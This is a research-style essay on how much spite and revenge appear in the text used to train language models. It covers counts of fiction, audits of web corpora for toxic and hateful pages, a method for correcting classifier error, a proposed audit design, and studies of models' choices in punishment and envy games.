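Fiction probably exaggerates the severity of revenge more than its frequency. At least nine of the ten Hitchcock plots involve a killing, a suicide or a plan to kill, while only about 13% of the acts of revenge in the Dutch survey were violent. The taste for severe punishment is old. In *Investigating Literary Motifs in Ancient and Medieval Novels with Large Language Models* (2025), deaths and punishments by means such as fire, crucifixion and beheading appear 39 times, almost as often as lavish meals (42 times).

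The amount of violence in fiction need not follow the amount in life. Talk of killing in films increased over the past 50 years, according to Ohio State University's *A rising trend of ‘murderous verbs’ in movies over 50 years* (2025). The researchers searched the subtitles of 166,534 films for statements such as "She killed X", excluding questions and denials, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the increase appeared in every genre. It continued even while violent crime in the United States was falling.

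The 10% figure is a share of stories, but estimating spite across a whole corpus requires a share of words. If, for illustration, a fifth of the words in each vengeance story concerned revenge, revenge would account for about 2% of the words in fiction. The earlier example assumed that 10% of fiction carries spite. Using 2% instead would cut fiction's contribution to the corpus-wide estimate from 0.20 to 0.04 percentage points, though including spite unrelated to revenge would raise it.

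A count of revenge also misses many punishments that audiences enjoy. *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) separates revenge from punishment by people unaffected by the offense, so its definition of revenge excludes most detectives and superheroes. Raney and Bryant suggest that nearly every drama with an injustice also includes an attempt to put it right, so stories in which a villain is punished are probably much more common than revenge stories.

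Software could eventually count revenge plots. *Themes of Revenge* (2022) describes a way to detect vengeful content automatically by comparing text with a typical revenge narrative. But themes are hard to recognize, because a story can be about revenge without using the word. In *A Classification Benchmark Based on the Literary Theme Ontology* (2026), the best classifiers scored only 0.50 on summaries of television episodes and 0.44 on subtitles, where 1 means a classifier found every theme and raised no false alarms. That test included only small language models, and larger ones may do better.

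### Conflict in 13 million passages

Films and television reach a corpus mainly as subtitles, summaries and reviews, so counts of their plots are weak evidence of what the text contains. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) studied training text directly. The researchers took about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and named the result NarraDolma. They used a language model to rate tens of thousands of passages, then trained smaller classifiers to imitate its ratings. They checked both against human ratings.

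Two of the 12 measured features are relevant to spite. *Conflict* is how much a passage centers on opposition or tension, and *focalization* is how much it presents events from a character's perspective.

| Type of text | Conflict | Character's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | High | High |
| Project Gutenberg (mostly older books) | High | High |
| Pages about crime and law | High | Low |
| Wikipedia | Low | Low |

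A court report and a novel may both describe a spiteful act, but the novel is more likely to include what the spiteful person thought and said. Pages about crime and law should therefore contain mainly described spite, while novels and personal stories should contain more voiced spite.

"High" here is relative, because most scores for conflict and perspective were close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Johnson and colleagues also oversampled narrative, taking about three-quarters of the passages from text that a classifier had judged more likely than not to be a story, so conflict must be even rarer in Dolma as a whole.

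The conflict score also covers much more than spite, including a character's struggle with a decision, an illness, a storm or a government office. It cannot identify a revenge plot, because three sentences are usually too few to contain both a wrong and the revenge for it. Adding more creative writing to a corpus would not have a predictable effect either, because pages of that type differed from one another about as much as pages in the whole sample did.

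### Stories about the cost of revenge

Many revenge stories are warnings. An innocent child dies in Dumas's novel, and in one of the Hitchcock episodes a father kills people he only suspects of murdering his son. If most revenge stories end like this, fiction could contain many descriptions of spite but very little endorsement of it.

Readers seem to think less of characters who take revenge. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,039 participants, all preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and methods were set in advance. In the first, 986 Polish students read about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. On a seven-point scale of moral condemnation, characters who took revenge scored 3.66 on average and characters who held back scored 2.20. Students condemned avengers who felt good afterwards more than those who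 felt bad.

However, 3.66 is below the middle of the scale. The students thought revenge was worse than restraint, but on average they did not think it was wrong.

The other three experiments did not include anyone who held back from revenge, and the effect of pleasure was less consistent in them. In one, 530 students imagined that they or a colleague had taken revenge. They rated avengers who felt good as slightly less moral than those who felt bad (2.23 against 2.47 out of 7), but condemned the act equally. In a similar experiment with 213 Americans, visible pleasure did not affect how moral the avenger seemed, but it made the avenger seem more competent (5.25 against 4.83).

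The avengers in these experiments were all imaginary, so the experiments come close to testing how people judge characters in very short stories. A novel gives readers far longer to grow attached to an avenger and to hate the villain. Sabo's *Fictional Contexts Mitigate Harm Judgments* also argues from five experiments that people condemn harm less when it is fictional or imagined. The same person could therefore enjoy Dantès's revenge and disapprove of a neighbor's.

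A reader who would never defend revenge in an argument may still post an enthusiastic review of the scene where the villain dies. That review expresses approval of revenge, even if the reader would add, when asked, that it was only a story.

### What a model could learn from these stories

A model might learn from revenge plots that spite is common. If it treated fiction as a record of events, it would overestimate how often people seek revenge, and especially how often they kill for it. As with murder in crime novels, this is probably the easiest mistake to avoid, because stories differ from factual writing in many ways that a model can detect.

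Another is that spite is how villains behave. Stories would then link spite with greed, deceit and cruelty, the kind of combination of traits that concerns the Center on Long-Term Risk. The link would be harmless unless later training brought out one of the other traits.

A model could also learn that punishing villains is satisfying. This is the lesson that best fits revenge plots, since the avenger is often the hero and often does more harm than the villain's offense seems to call for. It would be harder to notice than general malice, because a model could be kind to nearly everyone and still favor suffering for people it classed as wrongdoers, even when the suffering would deter nobody.

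Researchers do not know which of these lessons models learn. Johnson and colleagues did not test whether the stories in training text affect how models behave. Zillmann and Bryant's design would suit such a test. Researchers could train three copies of a small model on the same revenge stories, with forgiving endings for one copy, proportionate endings for another and harsh endings for the third, and then compare how severely each copy would punish a new offender. They could also change the narrator's comments while keeping the endings the same, to see whether the narrator's approval has its own effect.

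## Audits of web corpora: what has been counted and what has not

Games, surveys, headlines and plots are indirect evidence about the spite in a corpus. Researchers have also sampled corpora and labeled the pages directly, but for hate, violence and toxic language, not spite. Their results indicate how often pages promote harm and how often they only report it. Other studies measure how much of each type of text those same corpora contain.

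### Pages that promote harm and pages that report it

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, labeled 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni a detailed prompt covering five kinds of harm, including hate and violence, sexual content, and self-harm. For each kind, the model labeled a page toxic if it promoted the harm (for example, by endorsing terrorism), topical if it reported or discussed the harm (as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots does), and safe if it did neither.

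For hate and violence, the results were:

| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Topical pages per toxic page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6 |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 9 |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12 |

The ratios are approximate because the published percentages have only one decimal place. The first could be from about 5 to 8 and the last from about 10 to 14. Even so, pages that discuss hate and violence clearly outnumber pages that promote them.

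Topical pages are roughly those that describe harm, and toxic pages are roughly those that voice or endorse it. If spite follows the same pattern, a corpus contains several pages that describe spite for every page that voices or endorses it. But the pattern varies by subject. For sexual content in Common Crawl, toxic pages outnumbered topical ones, 2.2% to 0.5%.

Petty spite may also differ from hate and violence in who writes about it. Journalists and historians describe riots and terrorism at length but rarely cover a quarrel between neighbors. The neighbors may be the only ones who write about it, and they are more likely than journalists or historians to voice spite or defend it. The ratio of described to endorsed spite could therefore be much lower than 6 for petty acts.

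The toxic label also has a high threshold. Its examples for hate and violence are systematic promotion of ethnic hatred, explicit endorsement of terrorism and targeted harassment campaigns. A post gloating about ruining a neighbor's roses fits none of these. The topical label, by contrast, includes some pages that describe no harmful act, such as advice on countering hate.

The labels don't record motive, even when they flag something close to spite. One snippet that Mendu and colleagues took from a web page advises the reader to text a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, and then sit back and relax. The model labeled it toxic, but the purpose could be revenge, a prank or getting money out of him, and only revenge is likely to be spite.

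### Why another audit found twenty times as much

An earlier audit found far more hate in the same archive. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release from late 2020, which gave them 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They ran three hate-speech detectors on these pages:

- HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02%.
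- DELIMIT, a small language model trained on social media, flagged 5.24%.
- A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%, counting pages with at least three matches.

These figures are 20 to 32 times the 0.2% of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues labeled toxic for hate and violence. The samples came from different crawls, but the web is unlikely to have changed that much between them. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams defined and measured hate.

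The share of pages the term list flags depends heavily on how many matches it requires. The share was 17.78% when one match was enough and 1.16%, about a fifteenth as much, when ten were required. A page that quotes a slur to condemn it would count under the one-match rule, whereas the prompt should label it topical.

Each of the three detectors found clear examples of hate speech that the others missed, so their fairly similar totals may reflect different kinds of content and do not confirm one another. HateSonar picked up debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

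The unit of analysis also affects the count. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured toxic language in ten corpora with a classifier and a word list. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and a document counted as toxic if it contained at least one toxic sentence.

| Corpus | Type of text | Median length (tokens) | Toxic by classifier | Toxic by word list |
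|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 634 | 16.47% | 13.8% |
| C4 | Web pages | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 4,582 | 9.56% | 17.0% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 10 | 1.09% | 0.89% |

Under a rule like this, long documents are more likely to count as toxic simply because they contain more sentences. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the classifier flags one sentence in 200, rightly or wrongly. It would then flag about 5% of documents of median length for C4 and 15% of documents of median length for OpenWebText, close to the shares in the table. Length could explain most of the difference between these two corpora. It can't explain all the shares in the table, because at the same rate the classifier would have flagged most of the academic papers, and it didn't.

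Of all ten corpora, peS2o, which consists of academic papers, has the largest share of documents that count as toxic by the word list. Counting words instead of documents reverses this result, with about 140 possibly offensive words per million tokens in peS2o and about 480 in OpenWebText. A long paper may count as toxic because of a single such word, perhaps in a medical description or a quotation.

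C4's 0.01%, by contrast, is low because its developers had already removed every page that contained a word from a similar list, so a second list matched almost nothing. The classifier still flagged 5.75% of documents, so either the developers' list missed a good deal of toxic language or the classifier raises many false alarms, and probably both are true.

Language models also make mistakes when they score text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 score 2 million passages, mostly from historical books and newspapers, for violence and four kinds of prejudice. Passages scored above zero for violence more often than for any kind of prejudice, partly because the models they tried reacted to almost any description of a violent event. An older toxicity classifier was worse, giving higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacting to words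 such as "fear" and "army".

The same prompt can also produce very different results in different models. Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4 Omni, which found 79% of the pages that human experts considered toxic. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a smaller model from DeepSeek found 3%. Today's models would probably do better, but an audit's result would still depend on the combination of model and prompt.

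### Correcting a rate for mistakes

When a class is rare, even a very accurate tool can make more false alarms than correct finds. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of pages is truly toxic. The tool flags a proportion of these, called its sensitivity, and correctly leaves alone a proportion of all other pages, called its specificity. The share of pages it flags is then

$$\text{observed} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

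Solving for $\pi$ gives the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. For hate and violence, it found 61% of the toxic pages (a sensitivity of 0.61), and 73% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The test doesn't provide a usable specificity for the web, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with harmful and borderline pages. The results imply that the prompt wrongly flagged about 2% of the other pages in the test. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 2% of all web pages for hate and violence, but it flagged only 0.2% to 0.3%.

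The specificity on ordinary pages must therefore be at least about 0.997. Within the small range that remains, the estimate changes a great deal. For the 0.3% observed in C4 and FineWeb:

| Assumed specificity | True rate | Share of flagged pages that are truly toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.998 | 0.16% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.33% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.49% | 100% |

A change of one page in a thousand doubles the estimate. By comparison, sampling error with a million pages would move the observed 0.3% by only about 0.01 percentage points in either direction.

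Measuring specificity directly to this accuracy would mean checking thousands of harmless pages by hand. People could instead read a random sample of the flagged pages and record what share is truly toxic, which would take much less work. The true rate is the observed rate multiplied by that share and divided by the sensitivity. If the 73% from the test set held for all of FineWeb, the true rate would be 0.3% × 0.73 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.36%.

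These mistakes also affect the ratio of topical to toxic pages. According to Mendu and colleagues, the prompt did relatively badly on hate and violence because of pages that report a hateful statement or violent incident without defending it. If every false alarm was really a topical page, and the prompt labeled every toxic page it missed as topical, FineWeb would have about 10 topical pages per toxic page at a true toxic rate of 0.36%, and about 22 at a rate of 0.16%.

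A count of spite would be harder to correct for classification errors than a count of hate. Many of the prompt's errors already come from confusing reports with endorsements, and an audit of spite would also have to identify the motive. Its sensitivity and specificity would probably both be lower, and spite could be just as rare as hate.

### What a corpus is made of

Developers decide how much of each type of text a model is trained on. They begin with a crawl, extract the text, and discard pages that look broken, duplicated or objectionable. Many then apply a quality filter, add text from other sources and choose how often to draw on each. Most of the crawl is never used for training. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens and had 200 billion, about 12%, after basic cleaning and deduplication.

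Their classifier sorts the remaining pages by format and also assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as crime and law. Creative writing, a format that includes stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, makes up 1.9% of the text, close to the 2% that the first example assumed for fiction. Quality filters change this share considerably. The last row of the table applies the invented spite shares from the first example (10% for fiction and 3% or less for everything else).

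| Format | Cleaned sample | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Spite in the whole corpus | 0.79% | 0.62% | 1.17% |

The choice of filter affects the estimate more with the measured weights than it did with the fiction weight fixed at 2%. The estimate nearly doubles, from 0.62% under one filter to 1.17% under the other. Most of the difference comes from creative writing, which supplies almost half of the spite in the text that the DCLM-fasttext filter keeps.

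These weights have their own weaknesses. The classifier gives each page only its most prominent format, so readers' comments under a long news article count as news. Voiced spite in those comments would then add to the total for news instead of the total for comment sections. The classifier also makes mistakes. On pages where the large model it imitates was confident, it chose the same format 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% of the time for the hardest format.

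*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) classified documents from more than 90 Common Crawl releases. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of them, and conversation was scarce. Differences in method may explain why this seems at odds with the 8.3% for comment sections. The two studies used different categories, and one counted documents while the other counted tokens. Forum threads can be long, so they may make up a larger share of tokens than of documents.

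Developers also add text from outside the crawl. The English data that Parmar and colleagues assembled for their experiments totaled about 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share of English tokens |
|---|---|
| Web crawl | 73% |
| News | 7.7% |
| Conversation | 4.8% |
| Books | 2.9% |
| Scientific and other text | 12% |

If the crawl had the same mix of formats as the cleaned sample, news would make up about 14% of the whole collection, and comments and conversation about 11%. Creative writing would make up between 1.4% and 4.3%, depending on how many of the books were fiction. The weights from a crawl alone can therefore understate the share of text from the sources likely to contain the most spite.

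### What filters take out and leave in

Most filters aimed at offensive content work in one of three ways, according to Arnett and colleagues. FineWeb excludes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist, which removes pornography but does little about insults or hatred on other pages. C4 excludes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. The developers of Dolma, the corpus NarraDolma's passages came from, used a classifier to detect hateful text.

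A quality filter is a poor substitute for any of these. Luccioni and Viviano tested a common type, which scores each page by how well a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, can predict it. They divided their pages into thirds by this score. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11% of the worst third and 0.42% of the best. For hate speech, DELIMIT flagged 5.66% of the worst third and 5.77% of the best, so by this measure the score barely separated pages with hate speech from pages without it. HateSonar found a modest difference, 5.09% against 3.47%. Hateful text can be well written, and so can spiteful text.

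Toxicity filters remove valuable text along with toxic text. Parmar and colleagues found that pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protests were often high quality but also likely to score as toxic. Most were news articles. Removing them would reduce the amount of violence described in a corpus, even though the pages did not endorse it.

Filtering can therefore raise or lower the ratio of described to endorsed harm. In the first table, topical pages on hate and violence are nearly three times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute the higher topical shares in filtered corpora to their larger proportion of news, health and legal pages, and suggest that quality filters remove many of the shopping sites in the raw crawl. Toxic pages on hate and violence did not become rarer, so quality filtering seems to have increased the share of described harm while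 leaving the share of endorsed harm about the same.

Some developers may also rewrite text. Arnett and colleagues propose adding a content warning to mildly toxic historical passages and having a model produce a "detoxified" version of the worst ones. Rewriting could remove a narrator's approval of a cruel act but keep the act, so the text would describe spite without endorsing it. To find out what text a model was trained on, researchers should therefore sample the corpus after all these steps, not the original crawl.

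### An audit that would count spite

These audits label hate, violence, sexual content, prejudice and toxicity, along with topic, format and quality. None labels spite, revenge or people's motives for harming others, so the share of spite in each type of text remains a guess. Researchers could measure it with methods already tried in these audits.

Researchers would start by sampling passages separately from news, comment sections, fiction, blogs and everything else, taking more from small sources such as fiction than a random sample would. They would then weight each source's result by its share of tokens to estimate a rate for the whole corpus. Passages of several hundred words would work better than NarraDolma's three-sentence passages, which are usually too short to reveal revenge. Using passages of equal length would also prevent long documents from seeming more spiteful.

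Each passage in which someone harms another person, or wants to, would get these labels:

| Label | Options |
|---|---|
| Motive | Harm for its own sake, revenge, envy, gain, deterrence, fear, unclear |
| Cost to the person doing harm | Pays, neither pays nor gains, gains, unclear |
| Form | Described, voiced, endorsed, condemned (any combination) |
| Outcome | Whether the victim suffers, and whether the person who did it is satisfied, sorry or punished |
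| Status | Real, invented, unclear |

Labeling the motive and the cost would let researchers match their count to either the narrow or the broad rate from money-burning games. Labeling the outcome would show whether stories of revenge are mostly warnings. For revenge, a labeler would also have to judge whether the avenger wanted the suffering for its own sake or to teach a lesson.

The audit could grade endorsement on the scale that Arnett and colleagues used, where 0 is an objective mention, 1 is an implied attitude, 2 is a clearly stated attitude, and 3 is open promotion of hatred or violence. A neutral description of a murder and a passage about gardening would both score 0, so the audit needs a separate label for description.

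The motive will be unclear in many passages. Some readers of the whistleblower story saw malice where the story mentioned none, and labelers could do the same. If labelers could answer "unclear", the audit could report a range, from the number of passages that are definitely spiteful to the number that could be. Two people should independently label a good number of passages to show how reliable these judgments are. The experts who labeled pages for Mendu and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on motives would probably be lower.

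Because spite is likely to be rare, most of the reading would be wasted without some way of narrowing the search. Mendu and colleagues used a deliberately broad prompt that reduced a million pages to about 50,000 candidates and caught all of the roughly 200 harmful pages they tried it on. A similar screen could work for spite if people also read some of the passages that it rejects. In an invented example:

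1. The screen passes 5% of a million passages. People read 2,000 of these and judge 200 to be spiteful, which corresponds to 0.5% of the corpus.
2. People read 5,000 of the rejected passages and find five spiteful ones, which adds about 0.1%.
3. The estimate is 0.6%. Because it relies partly on only five passages, the addition in the second step could plausibly be anything from 0.03% to 0.22%.

Researchers who read only the passages that passed the screen would have missed about a sixth of the spite in this example, and possibly much more. If a language model does most of the labeling, researchers should test it against human labels for each source separately, since a model that labels spite correctly in forum posts may miss it in novels. The test set should also be large. Arnett and colleagues checked their models against human labels for only 15 passages.

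In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built an index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 text in Italian, German, Swiss German and French that could run any search in under two seconds. They argue that audits based on samples can miss rare clusters of harmful pages. A random sample is good enough for estimating an overall rate, and a search would be misleading because it finds only the wordings somebody thought to look for. But searching for phrases such as "it was worth it to see his face" could quickly collect unusual examples of spite for training a labeling model and testing whether the screen would have caught them.

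To compare the audit with behavior, people would also have to count all the ordinary acts in a random subset of passages, because the overrepresentation ratio depends on the odds that a described act is spiteful. Suppose they found 60 spiteful acts among 6,000 described acts. If one act in 2,000 is spiteful in real life, the text would overrepresent spiteful acts by a factor of about 20. With one in 61,000, the other rate from the example about everyday opportunities, the factor would be about 600. Even a perfect audit would leave that uncertainty, because the text doesn't show how many chances people get to harm one another.

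## Language models in punishment games: reading the text from the model

Researchers can audit a corpus only if they have it, and many developers do not publish theirs. Anyone can still test the finished model in the games that economists use on people, but its choices are uncertain evidence of how much spite its text contained. Later training may hide what a model learned, as Wu and Shi's whistleblower study suggested, and experiments with games give several more reasons for caution.

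### The steps between text and choice

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Given the start of a document, it writes a likely continuation. If the document describes an economic experiment, that continuation depends heavily on what people have written about such experiments. A base model that continues a description of a money-burning game may therefore reproduce the destruction rates in economics papers, and those rates are little evidence of how much spite the rest of its training text contains.

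Most developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people or an automated scoring system rate highly. Both can change how the model plays without changing the text it was first trained on.

Finally, the model may misread the rules in the experimenter's prompt, or treat a word such as "rival" as an instruction to compete.

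A simple formula shows how these steps combine. Let *u* be the rate at which the base model would burn money, *k* the factor by which later training changes that rate, and *m* the share of games in which the finished model burns money only because it misread the game or followed a cue in the prompt. The observed rate *b* is then

$$b = m + (1-m)\,k\,u$$

Suppose a finished model burns money in 2% of games. The base model might have burned it in 20%, with later training removing nine-tenths of that (*k* = 0.1, *m* = 0). Or the base model might never have burned any, with the 2% due entirely to misreading. An observed rate of zero fits any value of *u* if later training removed the behavior completely.

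No published study seems to have tested a language model in a money-burning or joy-of-destruction game. The nearest evidence comes from games about punishment.

### Punishing unfair players

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players, run on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each took the part of an uninvolved observer in a game with a single round:

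1. One player divided 30 points between himself and another player.
2. The observer saw the split and rated their own emotion on two scales, one for how pleasant it was and one for how intense.
3. The observer, who had 10 points, could pay a price of between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.
4. The observer rated their emotion again.

The models punished far more often than people did. Their odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, for example, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92% of the time.

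People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

The models' choices look more like a strict rule that any inequality deserves punishment than like spite. Wiping out the earnings of someone who kept one point more than half looks vindictive, but the models didn't punish equal splits, as a player who simply wanted others to lose would have. They could have learned such a rule from text about fairness as easily as from text about revenge.

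Asking about feelings also changed how much the models punished, although their training text stayed the same. When Liu, Dai and colleagues left out the emotion ratings, people and models both punished less, and the difference was larger for three of the four models than for people. The researchers conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that after writing down strong displeasure, a model tends to continue with a matching action.

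In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that answer directly with models that reason step by step first. They ran each model 100 times in each of six games. The table shows results from three of the games for pairs of models from three developers, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

| Model | Contributed to a common fund | Punished a player who had wronged it | Punished a player who had wronged someone else |
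|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 79% | 100% |

The reasoning models contributed less in every pair, including a fourth pair from Anthropic, where the rate fell only from 99% to 93%. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models also punished less in both games, while DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less on their own behalf but more on behalf of others.

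GPT-4o's pattern of punishment is hard to explain as revenge. It punished 13% of the time when it was the victim and 98% of the time when somebody else was. In the Dutch diary study, by contrast, victims were more likely than bystanders to confront an offender.

Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, with and without instructions to reason in steps. It contributed to the common fund in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Its training text was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

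The available options also matter. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each copy could join an institution where members could reward or punish one another. A token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All of the models rewarded more often than they punished, with between 0.00 and 0.88 punishments for every reward.

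GPT-4o was at the bottom of that range. It punished an offender in 98% of Li and Shirado's trials but hardly ever punished when it could also reward. Kindness may not be the reason, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a unit of punishment destroys four tokens in all. Still, the result suggests that games offering only punishment can overstate a model's readiness to harm, as Bauer and colleagues suspected of games in which people can harm others but not help them.

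### Punishing the players who gave most

None of these results involves harming someone who has behaved well, but Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found models that did this. The title refers to level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model's level depends on its size and the type of game, and stays the same across rounds.

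Teo had six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play Herrmann and colleagues' public-goods game with punishment. The next table shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means more generous players tended to be punished more. The last column shows the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

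| Parameters | All rounds | First round only | Link to punishment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

According to Andrews's analysis of the human data, people who contributed more received less punishment in most of the sixteen cities. Three of the six models punished high contributors more over the whole game. Two of those three, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, targeted high contributors most strongly in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Retaliation therefore cannot explain the first-round pattern, and the near-zero correlations in the last column suggest that retaliation played little part in later rounds either.

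Unprovoked punishment of the most generous player is a poor sign of spite or hostility to do-gooders in these models, though it would be a fairly good one in a person. Teo used a single model family to keep differences in training text out of the comparison, yet the direction of the effect still changed with model size. The choice of target also shifted substantially when Teo renamed the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" while keeping its price and effect the same. Teo treats the result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

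A model could also produce this pattern by misreading the prompt, which lists what each member put into the fund and then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each. A small model might write bigger numbers next to bigger numbers, or mistake "points" for a reward. An experimenter could test for number matching by listing what each member kept instead, because a model doing this would then punish the players who gave least.

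Another problem is that Teo's program counted a reply as zero punishment when it could not find a number in it. Teo expects this to have little effect on the targeting figures, but that is true only if unreadable replies were about equally common whether the other players had given much or little.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's score

The closest thing to a destruction game is a test of envy by Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*. Eight models each chose among four ways of giving points to themselves and to another model. They could change their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen. In one version, these were the options:

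| Option | Points for the model | Points for its peer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

A model that chooses B over A gives up one point to take five from its peer, the same ratio as in Abbink and Herrmann's money-burning game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B, and Mistral Small 3.2 usually did. Ramamoorthy and colleagues class Mistral as the most cooperative of the eight models because its stated reasons for the choice were fairness and mutual benefit. Someone who looked only at the points could call the same choice money burning.

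B also turns a deficit of two points into a lead of two, so a wish to win is enough to explain it. C and D would be better evidence of spite, because the model gives up more points than with B for the same two-point lead. Some models made sacrifices of this kind. After an aggressive move by its peer, Qwen 3 30B gave up four points to reduce the peer's score. In another version of the game, Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that heavily penalized its peer and also lowered its own score.

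Even these choices are weak evidence, because the prompt presented the task as a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or trailing. A model has no use for points outside the game, so comparing scores may have looked like the purpose of the task. Staněk and colleagues' three linked decisions would be a better test, because a prompt based on them would not need to mention winning.

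In a Federal Reserve paper, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models favored equal splits when dividing money in allocation games without a rival, and showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people usually do. But these preferences were easy to shift by changing the prompt, for example by hiding the social context.

### Models before later training

Testing base models would remove one unknown, the effect of later training. No published study seems to report how base models behave in a destruction game, or to compare how base and finished models punish. Studies have compared how the two cooperate, with conflicting results about what later training does.

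The largest is *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven families of models at three stages (base, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training). Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the base models cooperated most on average in each of the six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option. In a game where players can pay to benefit others, with the payoffs most favorable to giving, cooperation averaged 54% for base models, 16% after fine-tuning and 12% after preference training.

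The base models may have had no preference at all in that game, so this result may not mean that later training makes models less kind. A base model that picked an option at random would cooperate 50% of the time, and the base models' average stayed between 53% and 54% even when giving became much less worthwhile. In two other games, they cooperated in 70% to 87% of decisions, which random choice cannot explain.

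*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measured which answer Llama 3 8B favored at each layer as it processed a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The base model favored cooperation almost entirely by its later layers and continued to do so through the last layer. The instruction-trained version also favored cooperation, but shifted toward defection in the last layer. In Teo's public-goods game, by contrast, the instruction-trained models contributed more in the first round than the base models.

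Later training can therefore increase or decrease cooperation, depending on the model and the game. A refusal to cooperate is weak evidence of spite, because a merely selfish player would refuse too.

Base models may still predict people's behavior better than finished models do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and finished models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The researchers suggest that later training favors behavior people approve of, while real players bluff and retaliate.

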